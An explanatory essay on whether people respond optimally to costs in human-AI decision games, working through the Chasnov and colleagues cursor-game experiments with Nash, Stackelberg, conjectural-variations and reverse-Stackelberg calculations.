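# Whether humans respond optimally to costs in human-AI decision games

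## What does it mean to respond optimally to a cost?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed much of it in the 1940s to give economics a way to analyze small groups whose members have to anticipate one another. In 1950 John Nash added the concept now called Nash equilibrium. Researchers have since applied game theory to people who share a task with a machine, such as someone walking in a powered exoskeleton, a driver whose car also steers, or a clerk who approves an AI system's drafts.

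Models of human-AI decision games usually assume that the person picks the action with the lowest cost to her, given what the machine does. A designer can then calculate the person's behaviour instead of having to observe it. But the assumption might be false, or true of only some tasks. Testing it takes care, because "responding optimally" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

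### Costs, best responses and policies

A cost function takes the actions of both players and returns a number that one of the players tries to minimize. Economists more often write about payoffs or utilities, which are costs with the sign reversed.

A small game from the University of Washington makes a good worked example, because every quantity in it can be found with school calculus. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, had people play it against an algorithm. The human's action is a single number h, the horizontal position of a cursor, running from −1 at the left edge of the browser window to +1 at the right. The machine's action is another number, m, which the algorithm sets. The human's cost is

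c_H(h, m) = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

and the machine's cost is

c_M(h, m) = m²/2 + h² − hm.

Each function is shaped like a bowl over the plane of possible (h, m) pairs. The human's cost reaches its minimum of zero at h = 0.1, m = 0.7, and the machine's reaches zero at h = 0, m = 0. Neither player can reach its own minimum alone, because each controls only one of the two numbers. Game theorists call this a general-sum game because the players' costs are neither identical nor exact opposites. Chasnov and his colleagues chose the fractional coefficients so that the outcomes they wanted to tell apart would fall at well-separated points.

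A best response is the action that minimises a player's own cost, given what the other player does. To find the human's, hold m still and ask how the cost changes as h moves. The slope of c_H in the h direction is

h − m/3 + 2/15.

The cost is lowest where this slope is zero (the curve bends upwards everywhere, so the flat spot is a minimum and not a maximum), which gives

h = m/3 − 2/15.

The human's best response is h = 0.1 when m = 0.7 and h = 0 when m = 0.4. The slope of c_M in the m direction is m − h, so the machine's best response is m = h, the position of the human's cursor.

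A policy is a rule that sets a player's action as a function of the other player's action. "Always play −0.2" and "copy the cursor" are both policies. The distinction between an action and a policy matters because the best response to a machine that happens to be at 0.2 differs from the best response to a machine that will copy whatever the human does, even if the machine is at 0.2 in both cases.

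### The Nash point

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions in which each is a best response to the other. In this game both equations have to hold at once, h = m/3 − 2/15 and m = h. Put the second into the first:

h = h/3 − 2/15, so 2h/3 = −2/15, so h = −1/5.

The Nash point is therefore (−0.2, −0.2), and it is the only one because two straight lines with different slopes cross once. The human's cost there is 0.144 and the machine's is 0.02.

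In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) describe an "announcement test" for a Nash equilibrium. If all the players announced their choices at the same time, none would want to change their choice. The point (−0.2, −0.2) passes this test because neither the human nor the algorithm can lower their own cost by moving while the other stays at −0.2.

In one of Holt and Roth's interpretations, the equilibrium is a point where players may settle after adjusting to each other's moves. Suppose the cursor starts at 0.4 and the players take turns. The machine copies it, so m = 0.4. The human's best response is 0, and the machine copies again. The human then goes to −0.133, then −0.178, then −0.193, and every round removes two thirds of the remaining distance to −0.2. Each player only has to respond well to the other's last move, without knowing the other's cost function or the concept of a Nash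 equilibrium.

The human in the story is rather short-sighted, though. At every turn she acts as if the machine will stay where it is, even though it moves each time.

### When the human leads

In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the leader moves first and the follower replies. The leader chooses knowing that the follower will best-respond, and the resulting pair of actions is a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses "leader" and "follower" only for the order of play, not to suggest authority or skill.

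Let the machine copy the cursor at once, so that m = h whatever the human does. The human is then the leader, and her question has changed. She no longer asks which h is cheapest while m sits at some value, but which h is cheapest when m will come along with it. So substitute m = h into her cost:

c_H(h, h) = h²/2 + 7h²/30 − h²/3 + 2h/15 − 22h/75 + 12/125 = 2h²/5 − 4h/25 + 12/125.

The slope is 4h/5 − 4/25, which is zero at h = 1/5. The machine copies, and the human-led Stackelberg point is (0.2, 0.2).

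Her cost there is 0.080, down from 0.144 at the Nash point. The machine's cost is unchanged, because it equals h²/2 whenever m = h, which is 0.02 at both h = −0.2 and h = +0.2. The human therefore lowers her cost without raising the machine's, but this results from the coefficients in this game and isn't true of Stackelberg games generally. In general, at least where the follower has a single best response, leading cannot make the leader worse off than she would be at a Nash point, because she could always choose her Nash action and the follower would then reply with its own.

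If the machine were frozen at 0.2, the human at (0.2, 0.2) could lower her cost to 0.044 by moving to her best response, 0.2/3 − 2/15, or about −0.067. But the machine's policy is to follow her to −0.067, which would make her cost 0.108. Staying at 0.2 is therefore optimal given the machine's policy, though an observer who compared her choice only with the machine's current action would consider it an error. Chasnov and colleagues describe a policy as a constraint that the machine places on the human's optimisation problem. This seems the clearest description, because she is still minimising the same cost, but over a different set of available outcomes.

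The players can also swap roles. If the machine commits to an action first and the human responds with h = m/3 − 2/15, the machine's cost is lowest at m = −0.08, and the human replies with h = −0.16. Both players do slightly better than at the Nash point, though the human would much rather lead.

| Outcome | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest point of the human's cost | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
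| Lowest point of the machine's cost | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine-led Stackelberg equilibrium | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |

### Whose cost, exactly?

All of this assumes that the human is minimising c_H, the prescribed cost, which is a formula that the experimenters wrote down and assigned to the participant. But the participant acts on the perceived cost, meaning the cost as she sees it, feels it or believes it to be. Both are distinct from what actually happens to her, or to other people, as a result of her actions.

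Even in the cursor game, the three are not the same. Participants never saw the formula. They saw a rectangle and an instruction to keep it as small as possible. Its height was the square root of c_H, which made small differences near the bottom easier to notice. This change is harmless because it preserves the order of the costs, so the shortest rectangle and the lowest cost are still at the same cursor position. The participants' own comfort and patience may matter more than the square root. Their choices had hardly any real consequences, since everyone received the same two dollars for ten to fourteen minutes, however tall the rectangle had been.

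Suppose that one participant finds it a little tiring to hold the cursor away from the centre, so that her perceived cost is c_H plus an extra h²/2, a term invented here to keep the sums easy. Her best response becomes h = m/6 − 1/15, half the best response under the prescribed cost. If the machine's best response is still to copy her, the two now meet at (−0.08, −0.08). She is responding optimally to her perceived cost there, but not to the prescribed cost, under which she should be at −0.16 when the machine is at −0.08. Yet her prescribed cost at the meeting point is 0.111, lower than the 0.144 she would incur at the Nash point if she minimised the prescribed cost faithfully, because her reluctance to move left also keeps the machine from moving left.

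Outside the laboratory, the gaps can be far wider. For example, an overseer (a person who decides whether to check, correct or stop what an AI system does) might be a clerk who approves payment forms that an AI system fills in from invoices. One form in fifty is wrong. Comparing a form with its invoice takes her two minutes and always reveals any error.

Her firm deducts two points from her score for the time each comparison takes and 150 points for each wrong payment she lets through. These deductions are the prescribed cost. She loses three points on average (150 divided by 50) when she approves a form unread and two when she checks it, so by the firm's rule she should check every form.

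But after some weeks of forms without errors, she now believes that only about one in two hundred is wrong. Her perceived cost of approving a form unread is therefore three quarters of a point, and her best response to that perceived cost is to check nothing.

The firm's real loss from a wrong payment depends on the invoice. Suppose two minutes of her time cost the firm £1 and a wrong payment loses the whole sum. Checking a £20 stationery bill then saves 40 pence on average, which is less than the check costs, while checking a £20,000 bill for a machine tool saves £400. Based on the real losses, she should check the large invoices and approve the small ones unchecked.

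The three cost functions have three different best responses, and none of the differences comes from bad reasoning. The clerk is responding optimally to a wrong estimate of the error rate, though a manager who knows only the scoring rule will think she is careless. Telling her the true error rate would make her choices optimal under the scoring rule, but she would then spend her time checking stationery bills. To make her check the right invoices, the firm would have to change the rule.

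Anyone who builds a game model of such an office has to choose one of these costs, and the choice can determine the model's result. The review *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* warns that when people supply the payoffs and machines compute the equilibria, small misstatements in the payoffs can substantially change the outcome. The same applies when a modeller supplies payoffs on someone else's behalf.

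### Three claims that can come apart

The statement that people "respond optimally" to a machine may mean any of three things, and each can be false while another is true. The best-response claim is that the person minimises her cost given the machine's behaviour. The equilibrium claim is that play therefore settles at the predicted equilibrium. The welfare claim is that the outcome is good for the person.

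The best-response claim is about only one player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who argues that rational choice in games is not a special kind of rational choice. He treats other players' actions as facts about an uncertain world, like the weather, and an agent does the best she can given her beliefs about them. On this view, a person can best-respond to a machine that is broken, random or badly designed. If the algorithm in the cursor game stays at m = 0.4, a person who moves to h = 0 has responded optimally, even though (0, 0.4) is far from an equilibrium.

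That view also shows an ambiguity in the claim, since the person can respond optimally to what the machine does or to what she believes it does. In a simple game from the encyclopedia entry, Ann chooses up or down while Bob chooses left or right. Both score 1 for up-left or down-right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose Ann expects left and so plays up, while Bob expects down and so plays right. Both score 0 because each responded optimally to what they expected the other to do, but not to what the other actually did.

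Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, looked for the least that players need to know for their individually good choices to form an equilibrium. They call a player rational if he maximises his utility given his beliefs. If every player is rational, knows his own payoff function and knows what the others are choosing, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows immediately, because a best choice against known actions is a best response by definition. Players need to know more when they are unsure of each other's actions and have only conjectures (probabilities over what the other will do). With two players, both must know the game, each other's rationality and each other's conjectures, and the conjectures, rather than the choices, then form the equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger show by examples that none of these conditions can simply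 be dropped.

Very few people who face an adaptive machine have this knowledge. In the cursor game, the display hid the machine's action, and participants had only the rectangle to guide them. Play can still reach equilibrium, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Aumann and Brandenburger allow that players can arrive at an equilibrium by accident while knowing very little, and step-by-step adjustment, like the turn-taking above, is a less accidental route. But the claim that play reaches equilibrium needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that the person is trying to keep her cost down. Holt and Roth, surveying half a century of experiments, report that behaviour soon converges to equilibrium in some games, while equilibrium remains a poor predictor in others.

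Judging players by whether they play the equilibrium can also mislead, because a Nash action is guaranteed to be a best response only to the other side's Nash action. If the machine is stuck at 0.4, a person who holds the cursor at her equilibrium position of −0.2 incurs a cost of 0.036, but moving to 0 would reduce it to 0.016. Holt and Roth similarly note that advising each player to play an equilibrium strategy is sound only if the others follow their advice too.

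Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between playing the equilibrium strategy and responding optimally to an opponent. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each hand at random a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it breaks even on average, while paper wins every round. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* mentions macaques that played against computers running the equilibrium strategy and ended up playing the same hand more than 90 per cent of the time. Every hand does equally well against a truly random opponent, so the macaques had no better response available. They were still far from equilibrium, because an opponent free to react would have beaten them at once.

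The welfare claim needs a comparison before it means anything: good for the person relative to what? In the cursor game there is a neat way to see how little of the result is in her hands. Put her best response back into her cost function, and what remains is

(8/45)(m − 0.7)².

This is her minimum cost when the machine's action is fixed at m, and it does not depend on h. Her cost is 0 when the machine is at 0.7, 0.144 when it is at −0.2, and 0.514 when it is at −1, although she responds optimally in all three cases. A person can thus satisfy the best-response claim and still do badly, because an optimal response is only the best of the options the other player leaves available. A designer who controls the machine's policy, and not just a single action, has even more influence over those options.

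Two players can both respond optimally and still do worse than they could have. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting is the best response to either choice by the other, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran the first version at the RAND Corporation in January 1950 to show that the Nash equilibrium, here mutual defection, need not predict behaviour well. Holt and Roth recount that players in that experiment and in many later ones often managed some cooperation, and so earned more than they would have at the equilibrium. We cannot tell from their choices alone whether they failed to minimise their cost or minimised a perceived cost that includes fairness or the other player's good opinion.

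That last difficulty applies to experiments in this area generally. If the machine holds still at −0.2 and a participant's cursor comes to rest at −0.2, the result is equally consistent with a best response and with a preference for that spot on the screen. A best response is a rule that specifies an action for everything the machine might do, and a single resting point tests only one of those actions. To find out whether people follow the rule, an experimenter has to change the machine's behaviour while keeping the person's cost function the same, then check whether the person moves to the new best response. In the cursor game, a participant who follows the rule should move from −0.2 to +0.2 when the experimenter replaces a machine that holds still at −0.2 with one that copies her instantly.

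## Do people reach the predicted equilibrium when the machine adapts to them?

Chasnov and colleagues made that comparison with real participants and added five machines of intermediate speed. They collected the data in 2020 and published the study as a preprint in 2023 and in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025. The detailed statistics below come from the preprint. Two of the three experiments test where play settles when the machine adapts. In the third, which addresses a separate question, the machine chooses its policy to influence what the person does.

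Twenty people took part in the first experiment through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to do online studies. Each played fourteen forty-second trials, moving a mouse or a finger to keep the rectangle small. Chasnov adds in his doctoral thesis, *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality* (2024), that neither player had any information about the other's cost. Only the machine could observe the other player's action.

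The machine followed gradient descent, which means that at each step it moved its action a little way in the direction that lowered its own cost. The slope of its cost is m − h, so the rule is

new m = m − α(m − h).

The number α is the machine's adaptation rate. At α = 0 the machine never moves, and the experimenters fixed it at −0.2, its action in the Nash equilibrium. At α = 1 it jumps to the cursor's position at every step, so m = h. The other five rates were 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. The machine took sixty steps a second, so even at α = 0.003 it closes half the gap to a stationary cursor in just under four seconds. At α = 0.1 it does so in about a tenth of a second.

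Each participant faced every rate twice, in random order, once with normal controls and once with mirrored controls, where moving the mouse right moved h left. The mirroring was meant to stop people from memorising where the answer was. It also helps distinguish a response to the machine from a preference for one side of the screen. The person is at −0.2 at the Nash point and +0.2 at the human-led Stackelberg point, so mirroring swaps the two points' positions on the screen. Someone who liked to rest the cursor slightly right of centre would land on one equilibrium in half the trials and on the other in the rest, whatever the machine was doing.

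The participants did not behave like that. Their cursor positions averaged about −0.18 against the motionless machine and about +0.19 against the instant copier. These averages follow from the test statistics that Chasnov and colleagues report. The first differs significantly from the Stackelberg value but not from the Nash value, and the reverse is true of the second. As the machine's adaptation rate rose, the median positions moved from the Nash value to the Stackelberg value and the participants' costs fell.

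This is good evidence that people best-respond, but weaker evidence that the pair reaches equilibrium than the paper's title suggests, because the experimenters set the machine's half of the equilibrium themselves at both ends of the range. With the machine fixed at −0.2, the pair reaches the Nash point as soon as the person best-responds, and with the machine copying, it reaches the Stackelberg point as soon as she finds her best position. The two players adjust to each other only at the intermediate rates, where the equilibrium concepts give no exact prediction.

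### What the person has to work out

Reaching the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium against a machine that instantly copies the participant need not show strategic reasoning. When m = h, her cost is the single curve from the earlier calculation, 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which depends only on the cursor. She can sweep the cursor across the window, watch the bar and stop where it is shortest, even if she has no idea that a second player exists. Isa and colleagues, who later extended the experiment, suggest that quick responses help people to anticipate the AI. They may be right, but participants don't need to anticipate it to reach this equilibrium.

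The slow machine is the harder opponent. If she nudges the cursor, the bar changes at once because h has changed, then goes on changing as the machine catches up. What she learns from the nudge depends on how long she waits before judging it. Let r be the share of the machine's reaction that has happened by then. The change she sees per unit of movement is the slope of her cost in h plus r times its slope in m, and she stops searching when that sum is zero. Once the machine has caught up with her resting position, the condition is

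(2h/3 + 2/15) + r(2h/15 − 22/75) = 0, so h = (11r − 5)/(25 + 5r).

If she sees none of the reaction, r = 0 and she stops at −0.2. If she sees all of it, r = 1 and she stops at +0.2. Suppose, purely for illustration, that she judges each nudge half a second after making it:

| Adaptation rate | Time for the machine to close half the gap | Share of the reaction she sees | Where she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
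| 0 | never | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.003 | 3.8 s | 0.09 | −0.16 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 s | 0.26 | −0.08 |
| 0.03 | 0.4 s | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 s | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 s | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | at once | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Chasnov and colleagues ran a simulation based on much the same idea, and it reproduced the shift from Nash to Stackelberg. Their simulated person tries a small movement, lets the machine take some number of steps, compares the costs and moves in the direction that lowers the cost. They note that a person who followed only the slope of her cost with respect to her own action h, as the machine does with its action, would settle at the Nash point at every rate. The shift therefore shows that people respond to what actually happens to the bar, including the changes the machine causes.

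At every adaptation rate above zero, the machine eventually moves to wherever the cursor is resting. A patient person facing a machine with a rate of 0.003 could therefore move from −0.2 to +0.2 and wait. Her bar would be taller than at the Nash point for nearly four seconds, at first by about a quarter. It would then be shorter for the rest of the trial, and her cost would end up close to 0.080 instead of 0.144. So a person who settles near the Nash point against a slow machine is responding well to its current action but badly to its policy. In classical theory, she is short-sighted, and the Nash prediction for slow machines depends on her being so. One participant in the first experiment may have noticed this opportunity, commenting afterwards that the task "was abusable if you kept your cursor still".

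### A map that pulls people the wrong way

Isa and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds when the person controls two numbers, the cursor's horizontal and vertical positions, and whether it depends on what she can see. They ran four conditions with thirty people in each. In three, a circle grew and shrank with the participant's cost, and the games differed in whether each side controlled one number or two. In the fourth, each side controlled two numbers, and a seven-by-seven grid of shaded dots around the cursor replaced the circle. Each dot showed what the participant's cost would be at that spot, with lighter shades for lower costs.

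The experiment tested five rates of machine adaptation (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1). Each trial lasted 25 seconds, and the analysis used the median position over the last five seconds. In the two-number game, the person's position is (−0.25, −0.25) at the Nash equilibrium and (0.25, 0.25) at the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. With the circle, people ended near the Nash point at a rate of 0.001, near the centre of the screen at 0.01 and near the Stackelberg point at 0.1. The centre isn't an equilibrium of either kind, but the machine's cost is lowest there, so the machine did best at the intermediate rate of 0.01.

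The map gave participants more information about their own costs. With it, the overall trend was the same, but choices moved toward the Nash point, and at the middle rate participants' costs went up.

The reason is that the map's dots showed the cost of each cursor position on the assumption that the machine's action would not change. In the one-number game, a participant at the Stackelberg point has a cost of 0.080, and such a map would show a cost of 0.051 three squares to her left, at h = 0.05. But if she moved there and the machine copied her, her cost would be 0.089. The map would keep showing paler dots to the left until she reached the Nash point, where it would show no better spot nearby. Each step along the way would raise her cost.

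Isa and colleagues similarly suggest that people playing against a slow machine trust the map because its forecasts mostly come true. Against a fast machine, the shade under the cursor changes in ways the map did not predict, and people may go back to watching only that shade. They propose using eye-tracking to find out whether a person is relying on the map or the shade.

The explanation is persuasive, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The map showed cost by colour instead of size, and people may judge the two with different precision. Isa and colleagues also sampled the circle games 60 times a second and the map game 24 times. If the machine updated once per sample, as their algorithm implies, then at a rate of 0.01 it took 2.9 seconds to close half the gap in the map game, against 1.1 seconds in the circle games. Slower adaptation by itself pushes people toward the Nash point. The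 results at rates 0 and 1, where the step length makes no difference, would be the cleaner comparison, but the paper gives no test statistics for them.

The Nash-like choices at a rate of 0.001 call for similar caution. At every rate above zero, the machine started at (0.1, 0.1), close to its Nash action of (0.13, 0.13). At a rate of 0.001 and sixty steps a second, it takes about twelve seconds, or half the trial, to cover half of any distance. The person's best response to the machine's starting position is roughly (−0.24, −0.25), so she would have finished near the Nash point even if the two players had barely begun to adjust to each other.

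### When the machine estimates the person's policy

The machines described so far adapt only their actions. For their second experiment, with twenty new participants, Chasnov and colleagues built a machine that learns how the person reacts and adjusts its policy accordingly. Trials lasted twenty seconds and came in ten pairs.

In the first trial of the first pair, the machine copies the cursor, so m = h. A person who finds the shortest bar stops at h = 0.2, so the machine is also at 0.2. In the second trial, the machine adds a small constant, which Chasnov and colleagues set to 0.1 in their simulation. With m = h + 0.1, the shortest bar is at h = 0.183, which puts the machine at 0.283.

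Between the two trials, the machine's action rose by 0.083 and the person's fell by 0.017, so the ratio of her change to the machine's is −0.2. The machine uses this ratio as its conjecture about her policy, which is that h falls by a fifth of a unit for every unit m rises. Economists have long used the term "conjectural variation" for a guess about how the other side's action varies with one's own.

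Next, the machine calculates the m that minimizes its cost if the conjecture is right. Changing m affects that cost directly, at the rate m − h, and indirectly through the person's response, at the rate −0.2 × (2h − m). Setting the sum to zero gives m = 7h/6, so in the next pair of trials the machine plays 1.167 times the cursor position instead of copying it. The person then searches a different curve and settles at different points, the machine re-estimates the ratio, and the process repeats. If everyone responds exactly, the multiplier goes 1, 1.167, 1.257, 1.303 and approaches 1.351, with the remaining gap roughly halving each time.

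That process ends at a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, where each player's conjecture about the other matches the other's actual policy, and each player's policy is the best one given that conjecture. In this game, the stable equilibrium of this kind is at about (0.276, 0.373). The person's cost there is 0.060, lower than the 0.080 at the Stackelberg point. The machine's cost is 0.043, more than twice the 0.020 it began with.

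The machine does worse after learning about the person because, at each round, it optimises against the policy she had in the previous one. At the first update, given the conjecture of −0.2, the machine calculates that switching to m = 7h/6 will reduce its cost slightly, from 0.020 to 0.0195. But the conjecture describes how she responds to a machine that copies her. When the multiplier changes, her response changes too. She moves right to 0.244, and the machine's cost rises to 0.031.

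Real participants moved most of the way to the predicted equilibrium. The machine's estimates of their policies did not differ significantly from the theoretical values in any of the ten rounds. Chasnov and colleagues describe the overall shift as significant in policies but not in actions. In their table of exact tests, however, the average action (cursor position) in the last round was about 0.25, which differed significantly from both the starting value of 0.2 and the predicted value of 0.276. That is roughly two thirds of the predicted shift. Ten rounds are plenty for the calculation to settle, so the number of rounds doesn't explain the shortfall.

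Chasnov and colleagues take the agreement in policies to suggest that both humans and machines formed consistent conjectures about their opponent. This seems too strong for the humans. The paper's "policy" for a person is a ratio that the machine computed from two resting points. The person never saw m, so she could not have followed a rule that depended on it. The machine's policy was a fixed line in each trial, so her cost was again a single curve. A person who finds the bottom of one curve and then the bottom of another produces the predicted ratio without any conjecture about the machine.

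### Does play "converge"?

According to the paper's title, human adaptation "converges to game-theoretic equilibria". Convergence could mean that play settles at the point the theory predicts, or only that it settles somewhere. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people tracked a target with help from a robot, and the robot's estimates of what each person was trying to do levelled off within about fifteen seconds. The study calls the results "apparent Nash equilibria" because they are equilibria only under the model that the robot used to estimate the person's cost. In the cursor games, the experimenters prescribed the cost in advance, so these games can test whether play settles at the predicted point.

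Chasnov and colleagues base their case on t-tests, which compare the distance between an average and a predicted value with the distance that chance alone might produce. A large t-value is evidence of a difference, but a small one shows only that the test didn't detect a difference, as usually happens when the sample is small or noisy enough. "Not significantly different from the Nash equilibrium" is therefore a much weaker claim than "at the Nash equilibrium".

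The published statistics for the first experiment allow a rough estimate of how far the true average could plausibly be from the prediction. The 95 per cent interval for the average cursor position runs from about −0.21 to −0.15 against the motionless machine and from 0.15 to 0.22 against the instant copier. Both intervals contain the predicted value and are narrow in a window that runs from −1 to 1, so they give stronger evidence than the t-tests alone that the averages are close to the theory.

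Judging by the table's t and Cohen's d values, the first experiment's tests use about forty observations, though the paper states them as if there were twenty. Cohen's d is the distance from the prediction divided by the spread of the data, so dividing t by d gives the square root of the sample size. Presumably the analysis counted each person's two trials at a given rate separately. Two trials by the same person are not independent, so the intervals should be wider. In the worst case, where the second trial adds no information, they would run from about −0.22 to −0.14 and from 0.13 to 0.24. The conclusion still holds with these wider intervals, although it is based on only twenty people.

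Individuals can also vary a good deal around an accurate average. The standard deviation was about 0.09 against the motionless machine and 0.11 against the copier. If the spread was roughly bell-shaped, the person's typical position was more than 0.1 away from the average in around a third of trials. A designer can use the equilibrium to predict where most people will end up, but should allow for a wide margin when making predictions for a particular person.

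### Mistakes that cost almost nothing

People who are told to minimise a number stop 0.1 away from the minimum, perhaps because the error hardly changes the number. Any smooth curve is nearly flat at its lowest point. At the Nash point, with the machine's action fixed, an error of 0.1 in h raises the person's cost by 0.005, from 0.144 to 0.149. The bar shows the square root of the cost, so it grows by about 1.7 per cent. On a bar ten centimetres tall, that is less than two millimetres, which she has to notice while her hand is moving.

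Economists argued over this problem decades earlier. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid, and experimenters had found that people's bids differed from the Nash prediction. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that these tests measured how far each bid was from the predicted bid, when it would be more natural to measure how much expected payoff the bidder gave up. He concluded that, on that measure, the evidence was not strong enough to reject the simple equilibrium models. Cox, Smith and Walker, whose experiments he had criticised, replied in a comment with the same title that his critique depended on the premise that payoffs are the more natural data, and that he had reconsidered only a small part of the evidence.

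Harrison argued that flat payoffs could explain why behaviour missed the equilibrium. In the cursor games, the same argument also weakens the evidence from behaviour that reached it. If a person can be anywhere within 0.1 of the best point with almost no increase in cost, cost minimisation predicts a range rather than a single point. Behaviour within that range supports the theory only if rival theories predict behaviour outside it.

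The first experiment does well by that standard. Staying at −0.2 against the instant copier would make a person's bar 34 per cent taller than staying at +0.2, while staying at +0.2 against the motionless machine would make it 25 per cent taller than staying at −0.2. Those differences are easy to see, and people responded to them.

Participants came much less close to the predicted equilibrium in the second experiment. By the final round, the cursor should have moved from 0.2 to 0.276, but the average participant had only reached 0.25. The difference in cost is small, though. A participant who ignored the machine's new policy and stayed at 0.2 would see a cost bar only 2.3 per cent taller than the lowest she could achieve. At 0.25 the difference is about 0.3 per cent, and it's hard to believe that anyone could see it. The shortfall is therefore no evidence that people had stopped minimising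 their cost. But the experiment also gave them very little reason to move the rest of the way, so we can't tell whether they would have done so if the difference had been large enough to matter.

Participants were paid a flat two dollars, so mistakes cost them no money, which adds to the doubt. Their choices reflected some mixture of keeping the bar low, saving effort and wanting to do as asked. In questionnaires across all the experiments and their variants, the median rating was −2 for effort and −6 for performance, on scales from −10 to 10 where −10 meant perfect performance. People seem to have tried moderately hard and felt that they had done quite well. The lack of payment for accuracy arguably makes the results more impressive, but it also makes them a poor guide to situations where accuracy is tiring or mistakes cost real money.

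Chasnov and colleagues argue that their finding is general because people's choices followed the calculated optimum under many different machine policies and the finding did not depend on the particular cost functions. They repeated the experiments, with twenty participants in each, using Cobb–Douglas costs, which economists build by multiplying powers of the players' actions instead of adding squares. With these costs, the person's predicted action is 0.590 at the Nash equilibrium, 0.429 at the Stackelberg equilibrium and 0.392 at the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. The predicted movement is therefore downward, whereas it was upward with the original costs, and they report that the same shifts between equilibria appeared.

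The check with Cobb–Douglas costs makes it unlikely that the original results came from a peculiarity of bowl-shaped costs or from a general drift toward larger values of h. It does not answer the objection about flatness, because a Cobb–Douglas curve is also nearly flat around its best point. Answering that objection for the second experiment would require a game in which ignoring the machine's new policy makes the bar visibly taller.

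## Can a machine steer a person who responds optimally?

In Chasnov and colleagues' second experiment, the machine adapted its policy to the person and ended up with a higher cost than it began with. A different policy in the same cursor game brings the machine's cost down to zero, and it works because the person minimises her own cost.

### Committing to a rule

In the cursor game, a machine that leads by fixing an action does best by choosing m = −0.08, which gives it a cost of 0.016. It can reduce its cost further by committing to a policy, as a road authority does when it publishes tolls for each route and hour. Drivers then take those tolls into account when choosing their routes.

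*Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability* (Ho, Luh and Muralidharan, 1981) calls this a "reversed" Stackelberg problem because the leader announces a strategy first but acts second. In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a policy under which the follower's best response is the action the leader wants.

In the cursor game, the machine's cost is lowest at h = 0, m = 0, so it needs a policy that makes zero the person's best position. Consider policies of the form m = Lh, where L is a fixed number. With L = 1 the machine copies the cursor. Put m = Lh into the person's cost, and its slope as she moves the cursor is

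(1 − 2L/3 + 7L²/15)h + 2/15 − 22L/75.

The bracket is positive whatever L is, so her cost always has a single lowest point. That point is at h = 0 exactly when the other two terms cancel:

2/15 = 22L/75, so L = 5/11.

If the machine plays m = 5h/11, the person settles at zero, which puts the machine at zero too.

She stays at zero because moving the cursor left would not lower her cost. The move itself lowers her cost at a rate of 2/15 per unit, but the machine moves left 5/11 as far, and each unit of its movement raises her cost by 22/75. These effects cancel for a small move, and a larger move raises her cost. If the machine were fixed at zero, her best position would be about −0.133. Under the policy, moving there would raise her cost from 0.096 to 0.103.

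That 0.096 is worse for her than the 0.080 she gets against the copier but better than the 0.144 at the Nash point, so whether the machine has harmed her depends on which machine she would otherwise have faced.

Steering can raise the follower's cost far more in other games. *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) gives an example in which the leader picks a number l and the follower picks f. The leader's cost is (f − 5)² + l² and the follower's is l² + f² − lf. If the leader can only fix a number, its best choice is 2. The follower replies with 1, so the leader's cost is 20 and the follower's is 3. If the leader instead commits to the rule l = 2f − 10, the follower's cost becomes 3f² − 30f + 100, which is lowest at f = 5. The leader's cost falls to 0 and the follower's rises to 25, although the follower has again responded optimally.

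A follower who could walk away would probably reject that rule. Groot and colleagues point out that economists' contract models include a right to withdraw from a bad enough offer, while the usual reverse Stackelberg formulations do not directly include one.

The leader also needs a rule that the follower believes it will carry out. The simplest policy punishes every action except the desired one, but Ho and colleagues note that severe penalties may also hurt the leader, which makes them hard to believe. The policy m = 5h/11 is much milder. If the person stays at 0.2, the machine's cost is 0.026 under this policy and 0.020 if it copies her. Belief hardly matters here, though, because the program applies its rule regardless and she sees the effect on the bar.

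The policy is also unusual because it adds nothing to the machine's cost once the person complies. A firm that steers its staff with bonuses has to pay the bonuses. According to *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (2026), earlier work on incentives in control theory generally left out the expense of providing them.

### Finding the slope by trial and error

Calculating 5/11 uses the person's cost function, which a machine outside the laboratory would rarely know. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) studies leaders who don't know the follower's utility. In their third experiment, Chasnov and colleagues tested a simple method that doesn't need the person's cost function.

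Twenty new participants each played ten pairs of twenty-second trials. In the first trial of each pair, the machine played m = Lh, with L starting at 1. In the second, it used a slightly larger L. The machine recorded its median cost for each trial, and after each pair it changed L in the direction that had lowered that cost.

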